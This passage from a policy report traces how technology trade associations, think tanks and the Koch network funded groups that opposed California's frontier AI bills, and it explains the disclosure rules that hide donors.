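The grant appears in the sponsor's return as a payment from the sponsor to the recipient. Federal law also requires the sponsor to report how many accounts it holds, their combined value, and the totals paid into and out of them. The public return doesn't show which account funded which grant, so readers can't trace the grant past the sponsor.

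The recipient's records don't help much. An exempt organisation counts as a contributor, so a charity that receives such a grant lists the sponsor on its Schedule B. The recipient may know who recommended the grant, but donors can ask the sponsor to withhold their names. A recipient that doesn't know who the donor is could hardly change its positions to please them.

People use donor-advised funds for ordinary reasons, such as giving away shares or claiming a deduction in a good year and choosing charities later. A grant from a fund's sponsor is therefore not evidence of a corporate donor, even if the sponsor is in Silicon Valley. It is safer to record the grant as money of unknown origin and to calculate a group's technology funding twice, once without any such money and once with all of it. If a group gets 5% of its income from known technology companies and 20% from donor-advised funds,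 its technology funding is between 5% and 25% of its income, ignoring any other hidden gifts.

### One gift by four routes

Suppose an invented AI developer, Larkfield, wants to spend $100,000 on groups that share its dislike of a frontier AI bill.

Larkfield could join a trade association and pay the $100,000 as dues. The association's Form 990 would include the payment in its total income without naming Larkfield. If the association treats dues as payment for services, they don't belong on Schedule B. If it treats them as contributions, Schedule B would list a $100,000 payment with "N/A" in place of the name. An outsider could learn of the membership from the association's website or Larkfield's, but would probably have to guess how much Larkfield paid. This is the least misleading of the four routes, because people generally know that a trade association speaks for its members.

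Larkfield could instead grant the $100,000 directly to a think tank that is a 501(c)(3) charity. If the think tank receives $4 million in contributions and uses the 2% rule, its threshold is $80,000. It would have to name Larkfield to the IRS, but the public copy of Schedule B would show the $100,000 without Larkfield's name. If the think tank receives $6 million, the threshold is $120,000 and the gift would not appear on the schedule. Outsiders would learn of it only if Larkfield or the think tank chose to publish it. If Larkfield had paid through its own private foundation, the foundation's public return would have listed the grant and its recipient.

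If Larkfield gave through a donor-advised fund, the outsider would see a $100,000 grant from the sponsor to the think tank and no mention of Larkfield. The IRS might not see Larkfield's name either, because a sponsor that receives $1 billion a year in contributions and uses the 2% rule lists only donors who gave it more than $20 million. Donor-advised funds suit gifts to charities better than dues to a trade association, because the law limits the grants they can make to organisations that are not charities.

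The last route is to match employees' donations. Larkfield's staff give the think tank $100,000 and the company adds the same amount. The think tank might thank Larkfield for "matching gifts" in its annual report, or a payment platform might send the money under its own name. If Larkfield collects its employees' gifts through payroll, Schedule B normally lists the employer and not each employee, so the IRS could see $200,000 under Larkfield's name even though staff gave half of it. This can make the company look more influential than it is, because employees chose the recipient and the managers who worry about the bill may never have heard of the think tank.

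Larkfield may have given money even if none of these records mention it. A list of sponsors that included Larkfield would show that it had paid, but usually not how much or who at Larkfield had wanted to make the payment.

### The Supreme Court and donor lists

State governments could once collect more. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its Attorney General the same Schedule B they gave the IRS, including donors' names. Officials were supposed to keep the lists confidential and use them to investigate fraud. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative charity, and the Thomas More Law Center, a Christian legal group, withheld the names for years. They sued after California began enforcing the rule more strictly in 2010 and threatened them with fines.

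On 1 July 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for the charities by six votes to three in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. The majority relied on a 1958 case in which Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The Court held in that case that forcing a group to reveal its supporters can restrict freedom of association as effectively as more direct measures. In *Bonta* it applied a test called exacting scrutiny, under which a disclosure rule must serve an important public interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

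California's rule failed the second part, as Justia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) sets out. The Court accepted that preventing charity fraud was important, but found that the state collected every charity's list mainly for convenience. The state didn't use the lists to start investigations and had not shown that asking for them case by case would work any worse. Its promise of secrecy didn't save the rule, nor did the fact that the IRS already had the names. The state had also failed to keep that promise, since more than 1,800 of the forms had turned up on a public website.

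Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, suggested that the decision could also threaten other disclosure rules, including those for campaign contributions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021).

Two of the groups that commented on frontier AI bills, or that critics have grouped with those that did, supported the charities in court. EFF led a joint brief, and FIRE joined one led by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Reason Foundation's *Amicus Brief* lists FIRE under its former name, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education. FIRE's page *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Becerra* (the case's earlier name) says California required public disclosure. That overstates the rule, which required charities to give the names to the Attorney General.

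SCOTUSblog's docket for *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* doesn't list Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, R Street or TechFreedom as lead signers. For most joint briefs it lists only the first signer, so any of the four could have joined one without being listed. The "Chamber of Commerce" on the docket is the national US Chamber, not CalChamber or Chamber of Progress.

FIRE went further in a later case, writing a brief in support of First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion. In 2023 New Jersey's Attorney General had subpoenaed the nonprofit for the names, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. The ACLU joined FIRE's brief and the Supreme Court cited it, according to the ACLU of New Jersey's *ACLU Celebrates SCOTUS Decision Protecting Organizations From Speech Chilling State Subpoenas*. On 29 April 2026 the justices ruled unanimously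 that a group can challenge such a demand in federal court as soon as it arrives. They sent the case back for further proceedings, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), so whether New Jersey may have the names was still undecided.

These rulings took nothing out of public view, because California's lists were never meant to be public. They do affect future laws, because a state that wanted every advocacy group to name its corporate donors would have to show why it needed the names and why a narrower rule wouldn't work.

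### Privacy and hidden sponsors

The case for donor privacy is strongest for people who support unpopular causes. NAACP members in 1950s Alabama risked their jobs and safety if officials learned their names. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Free speech case attracts support from hundreds of diverse groups* (2021) quotes EFF's brief in *Bonta*, where EFF argued that speaking out on contentious issues still carries "a very real risk of harassment and intimidation". Groups with little in common politically supported the challenge, including the ACLU, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and conservative groups. EFF also has a direct interest in donor privacy. It writes in its donation policy that opponents have tried to obtain its donor records to intimidate supporters, some of whom work for institutions that dislike EFF.

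The same rules protect corporate donors. A legislator who receives a think tank's letter against an AI bill might read it differently if an AI developer had funded a quarter of the think tank's budget, but the law gives the legislator no way to find out. Several Democratic senators argued in *Bonta* that this kind of secrecy lets wealthy interests influence politics anonymously. Opponents of the 2020 tax rule made a similar argument about elections.

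A large company is much less vulnerable than an NAACP member was in 1958. It has lawyers and lobbyists, and it often funds groups openly. The privacy argument is therefore weaker for corporate donors, though it still applies because a company might fear retaliation from the officials who regulate it. The federal rules for public charities don't make this distinction, so a company that gives $1 million gets the same privacy as a schoolteacher who gives $5,000.

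Neither court ruling prevents a charity from voluntarily publishing every company gift above, say, $10,000 while keeping individuals' names private. Outsiders could then calculate what share of the group's funding came from AI developers without exposing any person to harassment, although gifts through donor-advised funds would still be missing unless the group knew who had recommended them.

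## Trade associations: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and their members

Trade associations openly say that companies fund them, so that part of the charge needs no proof. It still matters which companies were funding an association when it took a position on a bill, and whether the association ever opposes one of its funders.

### Chamber of Progress and its partners

Adam Kovacevich founded Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and launched it publicly in March 2021. He had led Google's policy and external affairs team, run government relations for the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats in Congress, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). He said the group would work on income inequality and climate change as well as the tech industry's usual concerns. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research centre, describes the group's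 purpose as communicating the industry's interests to Democratic lawmakers.

The group's centre-left label fits some of its positions better than others. Wikipedia's *Chamber of Progress* lists support for higher corporate taxes and for two federal voting-rights bills. But the group also opposed reclassifying some of California's ride-hailing and delivery drivers as employees, and it welcomed the vote by Amazon workers in Alabama against forming a union. These labour issues directly affected Uber, DoorDash and Amazon, which were all funding the group in 2021.

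Chamber of Progress calls its corporate funders "partners." Axios named thirteen of them when the group launched. Later lists appear in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) and in Dayen's *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (2025), published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*.

| Date | Companies named | Source |
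|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Amazon, Automattic, DoorDash, Facebook, Getaround, Google, Instacart, Lime, Twitter, Uber, Waymo, Wing, Zillow | Axios |
| August 2025 | Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Apple, Google | Bloomberg Government |
| October 2025 | Airbnb, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple, Uber | Dayen |

Amazon, Google and Uber are on both the first list and the latest. Eight companies on the latest list were not on the first: Airbnb, Andreessen Horowitz, Apple, Coinbase, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia and Ripple. Facebook, now Meta, and Twitter, now X, have left. None of the lists is described as complete, so DoorDash, for example, may still be a partner. Wikipedia's undated list also includes Lyft, Nuro, StubHub and Turo.

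The partners' stake in AI has grown. Most partners on the 2021 list were delivery, transport and internet companies. By 2025 the partners included Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI developers use; Midjourney, which makes an image generator; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in several AI startups. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on any of the lists.

Chamber of Progress wrote its letter against SB 1047 in March 2024, between the first list and the second. Google was probably a partner then, since it appears on all three lists. Meta left the group at some point in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), so it may have been paying in March but gone by August, when the group asked for a veto.

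### What the partners pay

Chamber of Progress took in $9.7 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* page, which summarises its tax returns. It classed 98.4% of its income as payment for "program services" and earned the rest from investments. Trade associations usually use that category for members' fees, so nearly all the money probably came from its partners.

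The group doesn't disclose how much each partner pays, according to Wikipedia. Google might provide a tenth of the group's income or more than half. Its share can't be estimated from the number of partners, because a large company may pay many times what a startup does. Google, Waymo and Wing also share a parent company, Alphabet, so three of the thirteen launch partners were one funder.

At the end of 2024 Chamber of Progress had net assets of $14.0 million, enough to cover about twenty months of spending at that year's rate. It could survive losing any single partner, and for a while all of them. Its income was about $1 million higher in 2024 than in 2023, although Meta left during 2024. Meta may already have paid its fee for that year, so the 2025 return will be a better guide to how much income the group lost when Meta left.

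### No vote and no veto

Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which announced the August letter urging a veto of SB 1047, includes the group's standard statement that its partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". The statement also says that the group doesn't speak for individual companies and keeps to its principles when partners disagree. Kovacevich told Axios much the same in 2021. He added that partners would not sit on the board, and contrasted this with other groups in Washington.

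If the statement is accurate, Google can't order the group to oppose a bill, a partner that likes a bill can't block the group from opposing it, and the partners can't decide the group's position by majority vote. This would limit the partners' power, but the evidence for it is the group's own statement.

Partners have no vote, but they can stop paying. Because they have few other ways to punish a position they dislike, the threat of leaving matters more than it would in an association whose members vote. Chamber of Progress has a director who manages company partnerships, according to its staff page *Brett Fleming*. The group can annoy one partner, but it can't keep annoying most of them. Kovacevich can easily predict how Google and Nvidia would view a licensing rule for AI models.

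Kovacevich may also simply agree with them. Dayen reported that several of his colleagues and board members had worked with him at Google, and people who spent years making Google's case may keep making it because they believe it. According to Wikipedia, Politico obtained emails in 2021 in which a Google employee asked colleagues to help Chamber of Progress fill a job and mentioned "regular communication" between the two organisations. The emails show close contact, but they don't show that Google chose the group's positions.

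Chamber of Progress's work on copyright matched its partners' interests. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration to intervene on the AI companies' side in lawsuits over training data, warning that damages could reach $1.5 trillion. At the time, authors and artists were suing two of its partners, Google and Midjourney, over copyright. But in 2024 it had led a court brief with NetChoice in support of Anthropic, which doesn't appear on any known list of its partners. A ruling for Anthropic would have helped Google too, so the brief is consistent with defending interests that AI companies share.

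### NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet

NetChoice began as a coalition of online businesses that wanted fewer barriers to e-commerce. Its members include Alphabet, Meta and X, according to *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, a press release from Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on social media. NetChoice is larger than Chamber of Progress, according to the figures in ProPublica's *Netchoice*, which end in 2023.

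| Year | Chamber of Progress: income | Chamber of Progress: spending | NetChoice: income | NetChoice: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.2m | $0 | $3.2m | $2.5m |
| 2021 | $10.6m | $6.2m | $14.6m | $12.7m |
| 2022 | $29.9m | $24.2m | $34.1m | $31.6m |
| 2023 | $8.7m | $6.5m | $15.3m | $13.2m |
| 2024 | $9.7m | $8.2m | – | – |

Both groups' income peaked in 2022, when Congress was considering antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms. Chamber of Progress had led opposition to an earlier version of those bills in 2021. A campaign against the bills is the most likely explanation for the peak, though the summaries don't show how the groups spent the extra money. Chamber of Progress spent $24.2 million in 2022, only $1.6 million of it on salaries.

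Whatever the money was for, companies tripled one group's budget in a year and then cut it back. The extra money could have let the group advocate much more without changing any of its positions. Chamber of Progress's budget didn't change like that in 2024, when California was debating SB 1047.

NetChoice classes almost all its income as contributions, so its Schedule B should show whether it depends on two or three large payers. Chamber of Progress reported no contributions in 2024, so it would have had none to list on Schedule B that year.

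NetChoice is best known for suing states. In 2021, it and CCIA challenged a Texas law on social media content moderation. Their complaint, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2023), describes them as trade associations "whose members have First Amendment rights". US courts let an association sue on its members' behalf if at least one member could have brought the case itself. Members can therefore benefit from a ruling without suing in their own names or having to explain the lawsuit to their customers.

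Members appear to pay for these cases through their general contributions, since NetChoice has almost no other income. Its income more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, the year of the Texas suit. Members may have decided to fund more litigation, which would fit the timing, but ProPublica's summary doesn't separate spending on lawsuits from spending on lobbying or advertising. The full Form 990 lists an organisation's five best-paid outside contractors, so payments to law firms may appear there.

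NetChoice opposed state regulation before it received large contributions. NetChoice's *About Us* says it won an injunction against a Maine law on minors' use of online services, which the state repealed in 2010, and later sued six states over internet sales taxes. Its total income in 2018 was only $1.5 million. Larger contributions since then probably explain how many cases it can now bring at once better than why it brings them. But its early members were also online businesses, so this history doesn't show what position NetChoice would have taken without company money.

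NetChoice also funds other groups. Issue One found that in 2024 it gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a conservative group that opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on children's use of social media. The grant made up more than three-quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. In 2023 NetChoice provided all of the $210,000 raised by the Stop Child Predators Coalition. Neither grant concerned frontier AI bills, but both show that a search for company money should cover the grants that trade associations make, because a company may indirectly fund a group that writes to legislators.

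CCIA, like NetChoice, is a 501(c)(6) organisation, and Meta is a member. TechNet does similar work, much of it in state capitals. Both groups' income would appear in their Form 990s. California lobbying reports give a rough idea of the associations' activity there. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending about $200,000 and CCIA reported $60,000, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies. Only part of that money went on SB 53, because the associations also lobbied on other bills, including one on children's chatbots. For Chamber of Progress, $200,000 is about 5% of what it spent in an average half-year in 2024.

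These trade associations mainly lobby and sue, and they can keep their members' payments private, whereas a super PAC spends money on elections and must name its donors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network. Andreessen Horowitz has backed both kinds of group.

### When members disagree

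A trade association's independence is easiest to see when its members disagree. Age verification has divided technology companies since at least 2024. Meta wants states to make app stores check users' ages, which would put the duty on Apple and Google. Apple and Google say individual apps are better placed to do it.

Chamber of Progress opposes every version, but the timing weakens this as evidence that it is independent of Meta, Apple and Google. Insurance Journal reported that the group became more aggressive on the issue after Meta left, so its strongest opposition to the bills Meta favours came when Meta was no longer paying it, while Apple and Google, which also opposed those bills, still were. Meta's membership may have restrained the group earlier. Meta may also have left because it was already losing the argument inside the group.

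CCIA is a better test of a single company's influence because Meta remained a member. Two people familiar with the matter told reporters that Meta had tried and failed to persuade CCIA to stop working against bills Meta supported. Meta acknowledged that it doesn't always agree with the association. NetChoice went further and sued to block some of the laws Meta preferred while Meta was still a member. A single large company evidently couldn't dictate either group's position. But neither case shows that an association will defy its members as a whole, since other members may have opposed what Meta wanted.

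Accountable Tech, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, interprets such disagreements differently. Its *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024) points out that Snap and X endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act while helping to fund NetChoice, which opposed it. The group argues that the companies were supporting reform in public and paying to defeat it in private. Snap and X may instead have belonged to NetChoice for other reasons and lost the argument over this bill. The public facts fit both explanations, and deciding between them would require knowing what the two companies told NetChoice in private.

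In September 2025, after Meta had left Chamber of Progress and stopped paying it, the association joined CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet in a court brief supporting Meta against Washington State. The state requires online platforms to disclose information about the political advertisements they carry, and the associations argued that this violates the First Amendment, according to CCIA (2025). Meta's fees can't explain why Chamber of Progress signed, but the remaining partners' interests could, because other platforms would benefit from the same ruling. The argument also resembles the compelled-speech objection to AI reporting rules, so a win could have helped AI developers too.

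### The companies' own letters on SB 1047

Meta, Google and Microsoft wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing open-source models such as its Llama. Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI also opposed the bill, and argued for federal rules instead in an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener.

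The associations made much the same case about investment and open-source AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a separate request for a veto, published by CCIA, in which the signatories said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" from developers. On SB 1047, then, the associations took the same position as the biggest companies that wrote letters. The companies may have influenced the associations, or they may have chosen to support associations that already agreed with them.

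AI companies disagreed about the bill, though. Anthropic filed as "support if amended", calling the bill's core aims worthy but asking for substantial changes. Lawmakers later made one of those changes by dropping the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic doesn't appear to have been a Chamber of Progress partner, so its letter is little evidence about that group.

NetChoice had a more awkward split with Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI and X, a prominent NetChoice member. Musk said publicly that California should probably pass SB 1047, but that same week NetChoice still signed the letter asking for a veto. Musk was speaking for himself, and X may never have raised the bill with NetChoice. TechNet's objection to the audits in Illinois's SB 315 might be a similar case, but only if OpenAI or Anthropic was a member at the time.

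An association can also raise objections that its members would rather not sign. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about SB 1047's whistleblower protections, while former OpenAI employees were complaining publicly about agreements that kept them quiet. A year later, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked lawmakers to remove the special whistleblower rules from SB 53. The contrast is only suggestive, because the bills were different and the companies' views may have changed, but the companies may have wanted more than they asked for in their own letters.

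Chamber of Progress has since called for national AI safety standards, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* two days after the November midterm elections. The request may still be consistent with what the industry wants. Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pushing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, and national standards would suit those companies if they replaced state laws. The request would be a clearer break with the industry if Chamber of Progress wanted Congress to leave the state laws in place.

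### Which kinds of independence they can claim

Chamber of Progress has a good claim to financial independence from any one company because it has savings and many partners. Neither it nor NetChoice could claim independence from technology companies as a class, since those companies seem to provide almost all of both groups' money.

Meta's failure to sway CCIA and NetChoice suggests that a single member can't dictate an association's decisions, and Chamber of Progress says its rules forbid this. None of the associations has shown that it would hold a position that most of its large members opposed, and it would be surprising if one did, since its job is to represent them.

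It barely makes sense to ask whether a trade association like Chamber of Progress would have taken the same view of SB 1047 without company money, because without that money the group would not exist. Kovacevich, a former Google executive, might have disliked the bill anyway, but a letter from him alone would have carried less weight.

Legislators can still learn from an association's arguments, but they should be careful about counting its opposition separately from its members'. Meta wrote its own letter against SB 1047 in 2024. It also belonged to NetChoice, CCIA and, for part of that year, Chamber of Progress, which all opposed the bill, so a tally of four objections may count Meta's four times.

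## Think tanks and other groups with mixed funding

Several groups that wrote against SB 1047 are neither trade associations nor charities with many small donors. R Street, TechFreedom, Engine and Context Fund signed the August 2024 letter asking for a veto. R Street's Adam Thierer had also signed the earlier coalition letter to Senator Wiener, as had staff of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank in Utah, and of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that studies regulation. ICLE has a copy of that letter on its website.

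Some think tanks make their funding easy to check. The Niskanen Center (2026) publishes a monthly list of donors who gave $10,000 or more and the amounts they gave. It withholds some names, including that of a $500,000 donor, but says it knows who all its donors are. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) names its corporate supporters, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the evidence on the six groups above comes from their funders' records.

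### R Street and TechFreedom

The R Street Institute (2020) said in a statement about a pandemic loan that "foundations, corporations and individuals" pay for its work. The foundation money is the easiest to trace. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a page compiled from tax returns, lists $28.3 million from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $7.1 million of that, the Knight Foundation $2.1 million and the United States Energy Foundation $1.9 million.

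The foundations' records show that some of this money had little to do with technology. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* lists a $1.25 million grant in 2018 for research on how Congress works. The Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* shows $600,000 over three years from 2024 for the think tank's work on government. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *R Street Institute* records general support from June 2025 and mainly describes R Street's election work. A funder that wants better-run elections has no obvious reason to care how R Street views an AI bill.

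Foundations may not be R Street's main source of income. From 2012 to 2017, foundations that InfluenceWatch calls left-leaning provided 26% of R Street's contributions and 71% of its foundation support, which implies that all foundations together provided about 37% of contributions. The other 63% came from companies, individuals and other donors, but no public source shows how much each group gave.

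Google is the only technology company on record as funding both R Street and TechFreedom. Gizmodo found both on Google's list of the groups that get "the most substantial contributions" from its public policy team, but the list gives no amounts and may be out of date. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (2021), a database of technology companies' funding of outside groups, notes that the Future of Music Coalition said Google kept listing it after the funding stopped in 2016. The list is therefore good evidence that Google has funded R Street and TechFreedom, but weaker evidence that it was funding them in 2024.

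TechFreedom is much smaller than R Street. It took in $1.26 million in 2020, and its 2019 donors included the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters, according to InfluenceWatch. The broadcasters' association represents radio and television companies, which compete with Google for advertising, so TechFreedom has taken money from both sides of that rivalry.

Both think tanks also get money from the network of nonprofits built by Charles Koch, the billionaire who runs the industrial company Koch, Inc. Stand Together Trust, one of those nonprofits, gave TechFreedom $280,000 and R Street $215,908 in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Another, Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, gave R Street $100,000 in 2024 and TechFreedom $40,000 in 2023, according to Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*.

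Granted AI's *R Street Institute* puts the think tank's annual revenue at $15.1 million but doesn't give the year. If revenue in 2024 was similar, the two Koch gifts made up about 2% of R Street's income, and it could easily have managed without them. Calculating the grant's share of TechFreedom's income would require the group's 2024 return, because its 2020 income is too old to compare with a 2024 grant.

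### Engine and Google

Engine says it speaks for startups. In August 2024, it sent Wiener its own letter opposing SB 1047 (Engine, 2024). The letter describes a community of "thousands" of startups but doesn't mention funders.

The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had given Engine undisclosed sums over the previous five years and had paid for a research paper that Engine released. Engine's three founders had all worked at Google, and guests sent their RSVPs for its 2011 launch party to a Google staff email address. Google and Engine had also used the same lobbying firm.

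The Intercept was reporting on research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group that argued Engine was "little more than a creation" of Google. According to the watchdog, a manager in Google's policy office set Engine up with several former employees. That is a stronger claim than saying Google funded Engine, because it concerns who decided to create the group.

Oracle, which was suing Google over intellectual property at the time, told Fortune (2016) that it was one of many contributors to the watchdog's project on Google. The watchdog's deputy director declined to name the others. Oracle's money doesn't make the evidence about Engine false, and emails and job histories can be checked regardless of who paid to collect them. But a reader who discounts Engine's letter because of Google's money has the same reason to be wary of the watchdog's conclusions.

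None of this shows what Google paid Engine in 2024. The only payment dated to that year is $75,000 from Stand Together Trust to the Engine Foundation, Engine's charity. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy* praises Engine for representing companies that lawmakers overlook by concentrating on Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple.

### The Abundance Institute, ICLE and Context Fund

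The Abundance Institute is more dependent on a single funder than any of the other groups is known to be. Stand Together Trust gave it $5,720,600 in 2024. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations* lists the institute's revenue that year as $7,096,663. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the Trust provided about 81% of its income. The institute ended the year with $1.5 million in assets, too little to replace the grant for long, so it is not financially independent of the Trust. The sources of the remaining $1.4 million in revenue are unknown and could include technology companies.

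ICLE takes money from individuals, foundations and businesses but doesn't disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch. It isn't on Stand Together Trust's list of grants for 2024, so it received no reportable grant from the Trust that year. It could have received one in another year or from another part of the Koch network, and the tax returns of the network's other foundations are the next place to look.

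Context Fund isn't on the Trust's list either, and the sources that identify the other groups' funders don't cover it. If it is a project of another organisation, its money may appear only in that organisation's return.

### The Koch network

Stand Together Trust is one of about a dozen related nonprofits, including the Charles Koch Foundation, the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and Stand Together Foundation. Several of them make grants. Charles Koch's son Chase is a director of the Trust, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*. Americans for Prosperity, the network's political arm, lobbies and campaigns in elections.

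These organisations pass money among themselves before giving it to outside groups. In 2024 the Charles Koch Charitable Fund gave the Trust $63 million and Stand Together Foundation gave it $50 million, together 74% of the contributions it received. The Trust files under its legal name, The Seminar Network, Inc., so a search for "Koch" could miss it. Because the sister organisations file separately, the network gave at least the amount in grants listed on the Trust's return.

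Technology policy is a small part of the Trust's work. It gave out $132 million in 2024, much of it for education, including $5.8 million to Khan Academy. R Street, TechFreedom, Engine and the Abundance Institute together received $6.3 million, just under 5% of the total, nearly all of it to the Abundance Institute. FIRE received $6.1 million. The Trust also gave $400,000 to the RAND Corporation and $220,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, so a grant from the Trust is weak evidence of a group's politics.

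The network's funding is more relevant to the coalition letter on SB 1047. Ten people signed the letter, nine of them on behalf of eight organisations. In 2024, the Trust gave money to three of those organisations and to close affiliates of two others.

| Organisation whose staff signed | Stand Together Trust grant, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 |
| ALEC Action | $297,400, to its sister charity, the American Legislative Exchange Council |
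| R Street Institute | $215,908 |
| American Consumer Institute | $34,000 |
| Center for Data Innovation | $10,885, to ITIF, its parent |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | None listed |
| Digital First Project | None listed |
| ICLE | None listed |

"Koch-funded" doesn't mean the same thing in every row because the amounts differ so much. Losing $10,885 would barely affect ITIF, while the Abundance Institute would have to close or find another major funder if it lost its Koch money. The return also gives only the year of each grant, so some of the money may have arrived after the letter was sent.

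The Trust's award letters forbid grantees to spend the money on lobbying, which would normally include asking legislators to withdraw a bill. This restriction has a limited effect because nearly all the larger grants were for general operating costs, and a think tank that uses a grant to pay its rent can spend other income on lobbying.

### What Americans for Prosperity asked for

The network has also lobbied on AI directly. In March 2025, Americans for Prosperity (2025) submitted ten pages of comments to the White House for its AI Action Plan. The group called SB 1047 "extraordinarily bad" and said it would have created "a massive bureaucracy". That exaggerates the bill that was vetoed, because lawmakers had already dropped the proposed regulator, although the final version still had a Board of Frontier Models.

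Americans for Prosperity asked for a moratorium to give Congress and federal regulators a "learning period" before they wrote new rules. It didn't say whether the moratorium should bind the states. But it complained about more than 800 state proposals, and it modeled the moratorium on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also warned that restricting open-source AI would invite a First Amendment challenge, which is closer to the free-speech objection than anything in the two coalition letters on SB 1047.

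Later that year Americans for Prosperity (2025) told the White House science office that rules written before modern AI could slow its use.

DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil-fuel industry, interpreted this work differently in its December 2025 article *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. It argued that the Koch network wants fossil fuels "and not renewable energy sources" to power AI, and that this could benefit Koch's oil and gas business.

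The March comments support part of that account. In them, Americans for Prosperity objected to state AI laws as "couched in fear of the technology" and asked the government to remove obstacles to new energy projects. But DeSmog's opening quotation joins two passages about a page apart. The phrase about seizing "the moment" introduces a request to speed up AI development in general, with examples from finance and medicine. The mention of "red tape" around energy comes later, after a discussion of permits.

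Americans for Prosperity's March comments cite nuclear reactors and a natural gas pipeline as examples of stalled energy projects, and mention without complaint that some data centres generate their own power from batteries, fuel cells or renewables. They don't ask for fossil fuels instead of renewables. DeSmog's evidence that the group prefers fossil fuels is mainly the group's $20 million campaign for the 2025 tax law, which cut clean-energy tax credits and which the group praised for opening land and sea to coal and oil leases. This is good evidence of what the group wants from energy policy. DeSmog reasonably infers a link to the group's AI work, but the March comments alone don't establish it.

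### Whether Koch money is industry money

The network has a financial stake in AI. Stand Together Trust put $4.5 million into an investment partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund in 2024 and owned 99.79% of it at the end of that year. According to DeSmog, Koch, Inc. said in October 2025 that its property business was moving into data centres. Koch also sells fuel, and more data centres would probably increase demand for natural gas. The network asked for some of the same things as the large AI developers that wanted the federal government to block state laws.

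The network and the technology industry were allies before that. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network*, published in December 2019, counted at least 32 policy groups and universities that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010. In 2017, executives of Engine and the Charles Koch Institute co-wrote an article defending internet platforms' legal immunity for what users post. In 2019, Americans for Prosperity ran advertisements urging state attorneys general not to "politicize" their antitrust investigations of technology companies.

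Those dates also support the opposite conclusion. Charles Koch helped found the libertarian Cato Institute in 1977 and has funded arguments against regulation ever since, in fields from education to energy. His network's view of SB 1047 was predictable from that history alone. The watchdog itself found it "less clear" what the Kochs gained from working with Google, although it pointed to their technology investments and their political data company, i360.

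The Trust's stake in the AI fund is also small. It was worth $6.3 million at the end of 2024, about 2% of the Trust's assets, and because the Trust is a charity, any profit must go to charitable work, not to the Koch family. Koch, Inc. has a more serious but indirect interest through its data centres and fuel sales. It isn't known to train frontier models, so it would lose money only if the bills slowed the whole industry enough to reduce demand for buildings and power.

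Charles Koch owns oil refineries and has always had reasons to dislike regulators, so the Koch network's long record of opposing regulation doesn't prove that it is disinterested. Still, an AI developer that funds a think tank is trying to avoid a specific cost, and the Koch network mostly isn't. Its grants are better described as ideological money from a donor with some investments in AI, and should be listed separately from gifts by AI developers.

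Eight organisations appear on the coalition letter, and one donor had recently supported five of them or their affiliates. A legislator may reasonably give their agreement less weight than eight independent judgments, even if no AI company had funded any of them.

### Mozilla's contract with Google

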